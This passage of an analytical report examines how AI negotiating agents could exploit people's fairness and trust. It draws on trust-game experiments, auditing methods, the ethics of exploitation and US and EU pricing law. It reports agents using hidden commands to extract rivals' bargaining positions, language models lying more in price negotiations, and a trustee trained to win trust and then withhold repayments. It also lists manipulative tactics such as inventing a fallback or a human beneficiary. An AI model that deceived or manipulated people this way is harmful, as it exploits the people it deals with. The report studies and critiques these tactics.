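The agents in the contest didn't negotiate with people, so it doesn't show that warmth wins better deals from people. In a side study, 259 people negotiated with the agents, but Vaccaro and colleagues used it only to compare how people and agents rated the experience. The ratings were moderately correlated (0.54). *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* gives more direct evidence that people respond to an agent's warmth, using a trust game with 400 Americans.

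The agent that claimed the most for itself used hidden commands to make other agents reveal their bargaining positions, so its result would clearly not carry over to people. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of agents. The agent with the best overall results prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation and reached a deal 81% of the time. It claimed more for itself than most others and still left its counterparts satisfied.

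### When people know they are training an AI

People may also change their behaviour to influence what an agent learns. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people respond to ultimatum offers and told some that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, those people refused more unfair offers than the others did. They gave up money to teach the AI to be fair, even when they would not face that AI themselves.

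An agent that learned from these refusals would overestimate how often people ordinarily refuse. In the first section's example, the agent had a fallback of 30 points and its best offer was 30. Suppose people accept that offer 70% of the time in ordinary life but 50% of the time when they are training an AI, and accept an offer of 40 points 90% of the time in ordinary life and 85% when training. Trained on this data, the agent would offer 40. The trainers' refusals would then lower the agent's average in ordinary life by only 1 point, from 58 to 57, while raising later responders' average from 21 points to 36.

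The error could harm the agent more in other games, and it is hard to remove. When participants returned for a second session and learned that their choices would no longer train anything, those who had trained the AI before still refused more often. So a designer can't recover ordinary behaviour just by retesting the same people. It would be better to compare them with new people whose choices aren't used for training, and to correct the acceptance rates by the difference.

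## How an agent can exploit predictable fairness

From a record of the offers people refuse, an agent can learn to be fair, but it can also learn how little each person will accept. An agent built to earn the most points uses this information to offer as little as it can, while one built to split equally offers half regardless. Exploitation therefore requires both a selfish objective and an accurate model of the other person.

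### One offer for everyone, or one for each person

In the population that Fehr and Schmidt fitted to ultimatum game results, 30% of responders accept any offer, 30% require at least a quarter of the pie, 30% require at least a third, and 10% require at least four-ninths. The table shows the average share of the pie a selfish proposer earns as its model of these responders improves.

| What the agent believes or knows | Its offers | Agent earns | Responders earn | Refusals |
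|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes people care only about money | 0 to everyone | 0.30 | 0 | 70% |
| Knows the mix of thresholds | 1/3 to everyone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 10% |
| Also knows who is in the more accommodating 60% | 1/4 to them, 4/9 to the rest | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0% |
| Knows each person's threshold | Exactly that threshold | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0% |

The bottom row comes from $0.3 \times 1 + 0.3 \times \frac34 + 0.3 \times \frac23 + 0.1 \times \frac59 = 0.78$. This is 0.18 more than the agent gets from a single offer of a third. Of that gain, 0.10 comes from deals that would otherwise have failed, since the most demanding tenth of people now get four-ninths instead of nothing. The other 0.08 comes from the responders as a whole. The agent's knowledge hurts those who mind unfairness least, because people who would accept anything fall from a third to nothing, and people who require a quarter fall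 from a third to a quarter.

In the third row, responders earn slightly more on average than they do from a single offer. Sorting people roughly prevents refusals but still leaves some of them with more than the least they would have accepted. The agent needs more detailed knowledge to take that surplus too.

The bottom row is worse for responders, by their own standards, than it looks. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, an offer at someone's threshold is worth no more to them than refusing it. After accounting for responders' dislike of getting less than the other side, the deal is worth an average of 0.15 to them with a single offer and zero with personalised offers.

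These figures assume that people accept when they are indifferent. In the 100-point game, the agent can avoid relying on that assumption by offering slightly more than each person's threshold (1, 26, 34 or 45 points), which lowers its average only from 78 to 77. Uncertainty about the thresholds lowers its average more. If the agent can't tell whether someone would accept 0 points or needs 25, offering 0 earns it more on average only if it is more than 75% sure that the person will accept.

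An agent can learn the mix of thresholds quickly. Katz and Kraus, in *Efficient agents for Cliff-Edge environments with a large set of decision options*, recorded the lowest ultimatum offers that Israeli students would accept out of 100 shekels, then had an agent make offers to these recorded responders. The agent started with a random offer and didn't know the rules. After each acceptance it also gave some credit to slightly lower offers, so it kept lowering its offer until someone refused. Over 34 encounters it averaged 52.6 shekels, while thirteen people who faced the same series of responders averaged 49.6. The agent played the series only once, so this is weak evidence that it learned better than people, but it clearly learned enough to do about as well.

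Katz and Kraus (2007), in *Gender-Sensitive Automated Negotiators*, then gave an agent separate models of men and women. This raised its payoff in almost all of the four one-shot games, so even a crude division of people can be profitable. The individual offers in the bottom row are still calculated values.

### A trustee trained on people's trust

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) is the main demonstration with live participants. Each participant played a ten-round trust game with a computer trustee. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the trustee returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount.

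The researchers built the trustee in three steps:

1. They recorded how 232 people invested when the trustee's repayments were random, and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next investment from the game so far.
2. They trained a trustee by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score to maximise) against this network, which stood in for people over a very large number of simulated games.
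3. They tested the trustee on new people.

One trustee, MAX, was designed to earn as much as possible and played 209 people. The other, FAIR, was designed to make the two players' total earnings equal and played 155. Both trustees used the same model of people.

MAX began with high repayments and then cut them sharply. If someone invested very little in an early round, it returned up to 75% to encourage them to invest more. In the last round, when it had no future investments to protect, it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than either the random trustee or FAIR. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MAX earned 273 units from people.

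In the money-maximising equilibrium, nobody invests, because a selfish trustee would return nothing in the last round and therefore has no reason to return anything earlier. An agent with that model of people would expect to earn nothing whatever it did. Against MAX, people earned on average twice their total investment minus 73 units, so those who invested less than about 137 of their 200 units ended up, on average, with less than the 200 they would have kept by investing nothing.

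FAIR also began with generous repayments to win people's trust, but it did so to equalise earnings. If someone invests $I$ units, equal earnings for that round require a repayment of $2I - 10$. This is negative when $I$ is below 5, so FAIR had to raise people's investments before it could equalise earnings. At an investment of 10, a repayment of 10 leaves both players with 20, and at an investment of 20, a repayment of 30 leaves both with 30. The earnings gap between the players was significantly smaller with FAIR than with either of the other trustees.

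Another of the researchers' tasks shows how much an accurate model matters, which the trust game doesn't because it included no trustee with an inaccurate model. People chose repeatedly between two squares while an adversary decided in advance which choices would earn a reward, with exactly 25 rewards for each square. The adversary got people to choose the square it was promoting 70% of the time. In simulations against the network trained on human choices, the same adversary achieved 76%, while an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm instead of on people achieved only 58%.

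A small model was enough for the trust game. Dezfouli and colleagues used a network with three memory units, partly because optimisation can lead an agent into situations its model predicts badly, as happened with Ficici and Pfeffer's selfish agent. Their MAX and FAIR agents did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

Whether MAX exploited *fairness* is less clear. People invested more after higher repayments, but a selfish investor who took high repayments as a sign of more to come would do the same. The network predicted investments without distinguishing fairness from self-interest. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can profit from predictable trust, whether or not that trust comes from social preferences. There was also no comparison between MAX and a simple hand-written plan, such as repaying half until the last round and then nothing, so the training may have added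 little.

How much an agent can take this way depends on how sharply people react. Suppose the agent moves second in ten rounds of the trust game, with payoffs of 70 each or 100 and 0, and the person stops trusting it once it takes everything. The agent earns the most, 730 points, by sharing nine times and taking 100 in the last round. Sharing every time would earn it 700, and taking everything in the first round only 370. Such a person loses 70 points to a selfish agent, all in the last round. MAX could start reducing its repayments earlier because investors who received a little less didn't all withdraw at once.

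Suspicion protects against this, but it also keeps earnings low when the partner is fair. When Zhang and colleagues had language models play the investor, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that they finished ahead of the MAX trustees trained against them. They were just as cautious with FAIR trustees, so both sides earned little. GPT-3.5 invested more and lost more, and its MAX trustee earned 377 units.

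### Different motives, different routes

In models of social preferences, an inequity-averse person compares their own payoff with what they think the agent gets, so the agent can gain by hiding its share. A responder with $\alpha = 1$ requires a third of the pie. If they believe there are 60 points to divide when there are really 100, they accept 20 and the agent keeps 80. The agent can also falsely claim to have a fallback, because inequity-averse responders accept less if they believe it has one.

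An agent can also exploit people who dislike being ahead by asking them for favours, as Gal and colleagues' trading agent did with players who were much better off.

Reciprocal people care about how kind the agent seems. An agent can seem kinder by doing early favours or by choosing which alternatives to show. At the refusal rates that Radke and colleagues found, a proposer who offers 2 points out of 10 averages 4.2 points when the visible alternative is an equal split, but 6.5 when the alternative is to offer nothing. An agent could also present its offer as the outcome of a fixed rule, since people often tolerate unfair offers more when nobody chose them.

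An agent may gain little by telling guilt-averse people that it expects them to be generous. When Ellingsen and colleagues told participants what their partners honestly expected, it had no detectable effect on generosity, and a selfish agent's claims would be less credible.

Telling people how much they could hurt you seems to work better. In Cardella's *Exploiting the guilt aversion of others*, second movers could either take $6 and leave the first mover with $X$, or take $4 and give the first mover $10. $X$ was either $0 or $6. First movers usually learned the value of $X$ and could then reveal it truthfully or stay silent.

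| What the second mover learned | Chose to give $10 |
|---|---|
| The first mover would otherwise get $0 | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Nothing | 7 of 61 (11%) |
| The first mover would otherwise get $6 | 2 of 33 (6%) |

At these rates, a first mover who faces getting nothing raises their average earnings from $1.15 to $4.00 by revealing it. A first mower who would get $6 anyway gains about 20 cents by staying silent. People barely used this advantage. They revealed the $0 70% of the time and the $6 60% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Cardella suggests that some didn't realise how much guilt they could cause, while others may have felt guilty about causing it or wanted to appear honest. An agent trained to maximise its earnings would learn to reveal the $0 and conceal the $6.

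The second movers' motive is uncertain. Cardella argues that it can't be inequity aversion, because giving $10 leaves the second mover $6 behind instead of $6 ahead. But that argument requires $\alpha$ to be at least as large as $\beta$, and Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis found many estimates where it is smaller. Someone whose $\beta$ exceeds their $\alpha$ by more than $1/3$ would give the $10. Someone who cares about the total payoff or about whoever has least might also give it, as Cardella acknowledges. The tactic can work even if the agent doesn't know which of these motives the second mover has.

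People may not respond to a machine's losses as they would to a person's, since they are much less generous when no person receives the machine's money. A selfish agent therefore has an incentive to draw attention to a human beneficiary, or to make one up.

| Motive | Tactic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being behind | Offer each person the least they will accept | Katz and Kraus tested one offer for a whole population, using recorded thresholds; individual offers are theory |
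| Dislike of being behind | Hide the agent's gain or invent a fallback | Theory |
| Concern for others when ahead | Ask better-off people for favours | Worked four times out of four for Gal and colleagues' agent |
| Reciprocity | Repay well early, then less | Worked for Dezfouli and colleagues, though investors may have been selfish |
| Reciprocity | Show people a worse alternative | People refused less, but experimenters chose the alternatives |
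| Guilt | Express high expectations | Honest expectations had no effect |
| Guilt | Reveal how much a selfish choice would hurt | Worked between people, though other motives could explain it |

### Language models and commercial agents

Language models can already out-bargain trained people over a price. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 negotiated with business students who had just taken a negotiation course. In 68 negotiations over only the price of a property, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the gains. In 40 negotiations over a job offer with several terms, it took an average of 46.2%, which was not significantly different from half. The students had received extra coaching before the job-offer negotiations.

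The study didn't measure whether the students cared about fairness, so the property result doesn't show that GPT-5 exploited it. The students ended up with less than an equal split and mostly agreed to it, but there are other possible explanations. GPT-5 was always the buyer, which may have been the easier role. The students may also have misjudged how much GPT-5 would pay, a mistake that would cost a selfish seller just as much.

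Deception is a more direct concern. When different language models negotiated with each other, those that another model judged to lie more than their opponents tended to get a larger share. Many lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate, for example, rose from 23% in negotiations over several issues to 50% in those over price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price bargaining relies on claims about costs and rival offers that the other side can't check. An agent would make the same kinds of claims to hide its gain or invent a fallback, though these results don't show that people would believe them.

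Walmart has also used automated negotiation to reach binding contracts with thousands of small suppliers, according to *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026). The paper describes sellers that bargain with many buyers at once through separate, sealed channels to find the one with the highest hidden valuation. Sealed channels would also suit personalised ultimatum offers, because someone offered nothing couldn't see that a more demanding person was getting four-ninths.

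None of this is field evidence that agents profit from people's fairness, and good field evidence is still lacking. A supplier who accepts a poor price from an agent may care a lot about fairness but have no better customer. To separate the effect of fairness from the effect of having no better customer, a researcher would need to know what the supplier would have accepted from an agent that ignored fairness, or randomly assign suppliers to agents with different models of people.

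### How far the experiments carry

Participants in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game received $0.40 plus a cent per unit, so someone who never invested would have left with $2.40. In a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency behind the work, Dezfouli called the research theoretical but its potential implications "quite staggering". The experiment is better evidence that the work is theoretical than that its implications are staggering. It shows that the method works on people in a game with fixed rules and five possible repayments, but it did not estimate what a company could earn by using the method on customers.

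Larger stakes could make exploitation harder or easier. People with more to lose may notice falling repayments sooner, and outside the laboratory they can often leave, complain or warn others. But Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders refuse offers less often when the sum is larger. If people accept a smaller share of a larger sum, a selfish agent can take more of it.

Companies may also know much more about people than experimenters do. Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure of Belief–Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game*, point out that anonymous players in experiments can't know each other's preferences. A company with years of a customer's past decisions could estimate them. Its estimates would be unreliable if the customer treats people and machines differently, and according to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, it is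 unclear whether people's fairness norms will hold against non-human negotiators. The evidence on machine partners suggests that appeals to generosity will lose more of their effect than threshold offers, because people's refusals change less than their giving does.

### Detecting steering

A person playing MAX sees only one series of repayments and can't easily tell a trustee that is exploiting them from one that is just stingy. Logs of behaviour may give an auditor more evidence. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose fitting a neural network with only four hidden units to each user's choices and rewards. They then calculate the network's fixed point, which is the preference it would settle into if the same event, such as choosing an option and getting no reward, kept happening. If this point lies outside the range found among people nobody is steering, an auditor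 treats that as evidence of manipulation.

The method has been tested on two tasks. In one, people choose between two options, and in the other, they must press a key for some symbols but not others. In the choice task, the fixed point after an unrewarded choice changed sign under manipulation, from −0.24 to +1.11. The method hasn't been shown to work in trust games or bargaining.

A test that needs many choices from each person would probably have trouble here, because an ultimatum responder may make only one. A personalised offer also doesn't have to change anyone's behaviour, since it matches the threshold a person already has. An auditor would do better to examine the agent's offers, for example by sending it test customers who want the same deal but have different histories of accepting and refusing. In the worked population, an agent that knows only the mix of thresholds offers everyone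 a third, while one that knows each person's threshold makes offers ranging from nothing to 44%.

Detecting that an agent is steering people also doesn't show why. FAIR, like MAX, deliberately changed people's investments, so a test that looks only for unusual behaviour might flag both. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to check who gained.

A company that wanted to exploit its users could use the same measurements to choose whom to target. George and colleagues found that a person's fixed point before any manipulation predicted how susceptible they would be (a correlation of −0.60), and that 36% of people resisted. They present the correlation as a way to identify people at risk in advance.

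## When such exploitation is wrong and what could limit it

So far in this report, exploiting someone has meant profiting from their predictable fairness or trust, which isn't always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) notes that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in the opponent's defence. Philosophers who object to exploitation usually mean taking unfair advantage of someone, the narrower definition that Wertheimer and Zwolinski (2001) gave in an earlier version of the same entry.

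### Exploitation, manipulation and hard bargaining

One side can take unfair advantage of the other even if both gain. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert pays a seller $1,000 for a bottle of water. Both are better off than without the sale, but the hiker is worse off than at a fair price. Philosophers disagree about what makes a price fair.

One proposal is that both sides should gain equally. Suppose a worker produces $10 an hour for an employer, needs at least $2 to subsist and has no other job options. At a wage of $3, the employer takes $7 of the $8 they gain together, which looks exploitative. But this standard fails to count the hiker as exploited. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the seller takes only 0.1% of the joint gain.

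Wertheimer proposed that a fair price is what something would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side can take special advantage of the other's vulnerabilities or poor judgement. John Locke held a similar view in 1661. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because that was the going rate there. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sold for 100.

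An agent that offers each person the least they will accept treats everyone like Locke's captain. Wertheimer's standard is less useful for deciding what single offer would be fair in an ultimatum game, because the game has no market. Competition among responders would push the offer toward zero, while competition among proposers would push it toward the full sum.

Manipulation is a separate wrong. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define it as hidden influence that uses a person's cognitive or emotional weaknesses to steer their decisions. Persuasion appeals openly to the person's judgement, and coercion takes away their acceptable alternatives. Manipulation doesn't require a lie. In one of the paper's examples, Uber's app told drivers who wanted to stop that they were just short of an arbitrary earnings target.

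An agent can exploit people without manipulating them, for example by openly offering 1 point out of 100 to someone it knows will take it. Dezfouli and colleagues' FAIR trustee arguably did the reverse when it steered people into investing more, without telling them why, in order to equalise earnings.

Hard bargaining needn't be either. A negotiator who opens with a steep demand, keeps their limit secret and is ready to walk away puts pressure on the other side, but the other side can see the demand and look for a better deal. A rough test for manipulation is whether a tactic would still work if the agent explained it. A steep demand often would, but pretending that there are only 60 points to divide wouldn't, and neither would repaying generously at first in order to keep more later. The test misses some exploitation, though, since the hiker would pay $1,000 however candid the seller was.

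### The argument against personalised offers

Someone who objects to an agent that profits from people's fairness could argue:

1. The agent knows roughly the least that this person will accept.
2. That amount is low because the person is generous or trusting.
3. The agent therefore offers them less than it would offer someone more demanding.
4. Offering someone less because they are generous or trusting takes unfair advantage of them.
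5. So the agent exploits them.

The first premise isn't yet true of the agents in the experiments, but a company with long customer records could come closer to making it true.

The second premise is the weakest, at least for ultimatum offers. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the people who accept the lowest offers have $\alpha = 0$ and may be perfectly selfish. People who care about the proposer's payoff or urgently need the money will also accept very low offers. An agent that sees only acceptances can't tell these people apart. The premise is safer when people give something up, as when better-off players in Gal and colleagues' trading game agreed to trades that cost them points.

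But the argument doesn't need that premise. On Wertheimer's standard, it is unfair to single out people who accept little, whether they do so out of generosity, selfishness or need. Generosity arguably makes it worse, because the agent turns a good trait into a disadvantage for the person who has it.

The third premise holds for any agent that knows people's thresholds and wants as many points as possible.

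The fourth premise is moral, and it also raises the question of whom to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Benjamin Ferguson's view that one party exploits another only if they gain unfairly and believe, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other. Ferguson thinks unfair deals are very common, but that usually neither side knows who is getting too much. A company whose agent has estimated the customer's limit can't easily claim that ignorance. The agent itself probably has no beliefs about right and wrong, but a company that trains it to earn as much as possible and never checks its offers ought to know what the agent might do.

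### Four objections

People bargain this way too, as a defender of such agents could point out. Car dealers size up their customers and adjust the price, but they have to guess from a short conversation. Susser and colleagues argue that digital surveillance makes people's weaknesses much easier to find, and that platforms can adapt to each user and reach millions of them. In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026), George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that buyers used to be more or less anonymous when a seller set the price.

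People also show restraint that an agent may not. In Cardella's experiment, participants barely used an opportunity to profit from other people's guilt. But scale alone can't make an acceptable act wrong, so if a dealer may exploit one customer this way, the objection to an agent doing it to everyone must be to the combined effect.

A harder objection is that the person agreed. Suppose a company has the right not to deal with someone, but a deal would benefit them both, both consent, and nobody else is harmed. According to what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, making that deal can't be morally worse than making none. On this view, nobody should blame people who sell generators at inflated prices after a disaster, because nobody blames those who stay at home. *Exploitation’s Grounding Problem* adds that consent is probably valid in many typical cases of exploitation. If valid consent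 makes an otherwise wrong act permissible, many of those cases are probably not wrong.

Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim. Even if it is true, many of the tactics in the previous section don't meet its conditions. Someone who doesn't know how much there is to divide has not given informed consent to the split. An offer exactly at a person's threshold would leave them with more money, but in Fehr and Schmidt's model they value accepting it no more than refusing it.

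The deal may also harm others by eroding trust. Suppose 100 agents play the trust game with payoffs of 70 each or 100 and 0, and 75 of them share when trusted. If 33 of those 75 start to take everything, the sharing rate falls to 42%, just below the 3/7 (about 43%) that a selfish first mover needs to trust them. If people can't tell the agents apart, they stop trusting any of them, and each of the 42 honest agents gets 30 points instead of 70. The objection is much stronger for a low offer that the agent makes openly to everyone, because the person knows the terms and the agent isn't using anyone's trust.

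An equilibrium agent would offer even less, as the defender could also point out, and people might well earn more from an agent that understands them. But a seller of water can't justify charging $1,000 by pointing to someone who would charge $2,000. The equilibrium agent is also an unlikely alternative, because people refuse so many of its offers that a company would soon replace it. A more realistic alternative is an agent that knows how people respond in general and makes everyone the same offer.

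An agent that negotiates for someone owes them loyalty, and its owner could reasonably complain if it gave their money away to strangers. Loyalty therefore counts against a general duty to be generous. But it only determines whose interests the agent should serve, and can't permit the agent to do what its owner may not do. If it would be wrong for a shopkeeper to overcharge a confused customer, it is also wrong for the shopkeeper's agent.

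Competition makes it harder for a company to hold back, because it may lose business to one that doesn't. The encyclopedia describes Gabriel Wollner's similar idea that an economic structure exploits people when someone in a given position has to take unfair advantage of others to maximise revenue. This pressure is a reason for rules that bind all companies at once.

### What each limit would cost

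We can roughly estimate what different limits would cost by using the population that Fehr and Schmidt fitted to ultimatum game results. The table shows the average shares of the pie when a selfish agent makes the offers that are best for itself under each limit, and the last row shows an equal split.

| Limit | Offers | Agent earns | People earn | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each person's threshold | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0% |
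| No inference about individuals | 1/3 to everyone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 10% |
| Minimum offer of 40% | 40% to most people, 4/9 to the most demanding tenth | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0% |
| Both of these limits | 4/9 to everyone | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0% |
| Equal-gain objective | 1/2 to everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |

A company that gives its agent the objective of splitting gains equally gets a tenth of the pie less than it would by making everyone the best single offer, while the people its agent deals with get two-tenths more. But this objective works badly when someone is desperate. An agent that split the gain equally with the lost hiker would charge about $500,000 for the water.

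An agent could instead maximise the product of the two sides' gains, like the Nash-bargaining agent in the trading game, but measure those gains in utility. If both sides value each dollar equally, this gives an equal split. But suppose a company and a person are splitting \$100. The company values every dollar equally, while the person values $x$ dollars at $\sqrt{x}$ because the first few dollars matter most to them. The agent then maximises $(100-x)\sqrt{x}$, which gives the person only about \$33.

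Equal gains also depend on the alternatives people start with. If a seller would take $100 for a phone and a buyer would pay $200, the equal-gain price is $150. That price looks less fair if the seller would take $100 only because a thief has robbed her and she needs cash today. The agent also has to learn both sides' limits to find this price, and a ban on individual inference would keep it from doing so.

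Such a ban also hurts some people, since the most demanding tenth in the table lose their deals. The New Jersey Globe's *Sherrill signs law banning 'surveillance pricing' on groceries* (2026) reports that business groups, worried about discounts, warned that New Jersey's ban could jeopardise loyalty programmes. An agent might also get around the ban by sorting people into groups, as Katz and Kraus's agent did with men and women.

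Minimum terms do surprisingly well in the table. An agent that must offer at least 40% but may still use what it knows about individuals earns about as much as one that makes the best single offer without a minimum, and people earn a third more. Outside a game, however, a regulator would have to know how much there is to divide, and companies have good reason to understate it. A fixed minimum price avoids this problem but prevents deals in which the joint gain is too small. Some philosophers would set the minimum at what people need to live on, which makes sense for wages but can't be used to price a single purchase, such as one apple.

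A company could also disclose that its agent is a machine and who receives the agent's earnings. This makes people's consent better informed, but it can reduce cooperation because of the machine penalty. Naming a real person who benefits may win back some generosity, so a disclosure rule has to require that these claims be true. Disclosure also doesn't improve the offer, and someone with no other seller may still have to accept it.

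The audit with test customers suggested earlier doesn't require access to the agent's code. Smalley describes a simple one, in which a San Francisco reporter changed a browser's location and found that customers elsewhere paid less for the same New York hotel rooms. Smaller differences take more tests to detect. If two types of customer get offers that differ by 5 points on average, and offers within each type have a standard deviation of 10, an auditor needs about 63 test customers of each type for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The auditor also has to rule out innocent reasons for the gap, such as delivery costs. Because the audit only compares customers with each other, it would miss an agent that offers everyone 1 point.

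### European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and two of its prohibitions on uses of AI are relevant here.

Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting people's vulnerabilities. These must be due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation, according to a summary by EPR, a European network of disability-service providers. Both prohibitions apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

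Ordinary fairness is not a protected vulnerability under this law. A healthy, financially secure adult who accepts low offers out of generosity doesn't fall into any of the categories in Article 5(1)(b), but an agent that targeted people because they were poor might breach that provision.

The prohibition on manipulation doesn't depend on the kind of vulnerability, so it could apply to an agent that lies about how much there is to divide. But a low offer made openly doesn't impair anyone's ability to decide, and losing a few dollars on one deal is unlikely to count as significant harm. The harm may also depend on what the deal is compared with, since someone who accepts a poor deal is usually better off than with no deal and worse off only than with a fair one.

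The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets these prohibitions. They can help companies and regulators, but Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that they are not binding.

### American rules on individual prices

Several American states and cities have instead restricted "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses personal data to set a particular person's price. Skadden (2026) distinguishes this from storewide sales and surges in ride prices, which change the price for everyone.

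| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Large food retailers and food delivery services may not use personal data to charge someone more for groceries | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services may not use surveillance pricing | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Sellers may not use personal data to set prices for groceries and related household goods | Takes effect on 1 August 2027 |
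| New York State | Sellers must disclose personalised algorithmic prices | In force; a ban passed the legislature in June 2026 but was still unsigned in mid-November |
| Seattle | Ban on surveillance pricing | Became law in October 2026 |
| New York City | Ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Council approved it on 12 November 2026 |

These bans can protect fair-minded people without classing them as vulnerable. According to the State of New Jersey, its law prevents businesses from charging different prices based on what an algorithm predicts a shopper is willing or able to pay. That prediction estimates the buyer's equivalent of an acceptance threshold, and the ban applies whether the shopper would pay more out of generosity, carelessness or need.

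However, the exceptions could allow similar results. Inside Privacy's *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing* (2026) reports that Maryland's ban doesn't apply if consumers consent. Connecticut exempts discounts, so a seller could set a high list price and give each customer a different private discount. Consumer Reports' *Statement on the signing of Connecticut’s surveillance pricing bill into law* calls for the state to require sellers to publish their discounts, so that businesses can't secretly profile people and offer them different prices.

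New York State's disclosure rule is weaker still. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* requires the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Countdown to Data Privacy Day* (2026) points out that a seller who displays it may keep using the data.

Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for shops that post prices, so it is less clear how they apply to an agent that haggles. The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) defines personal data to include any information that someone can reasonably link to an identifiable consumer. That would probably include the offers a logged-in customer has refused.

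Consumer pricing laws, such as rules about grocery prices, don't protect a small supplier that bargains with a company's agent or a job applicant whom an agent offers the lowest salary they will take. However, Smalley reports that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to charge some consumers more and pay some workers less.
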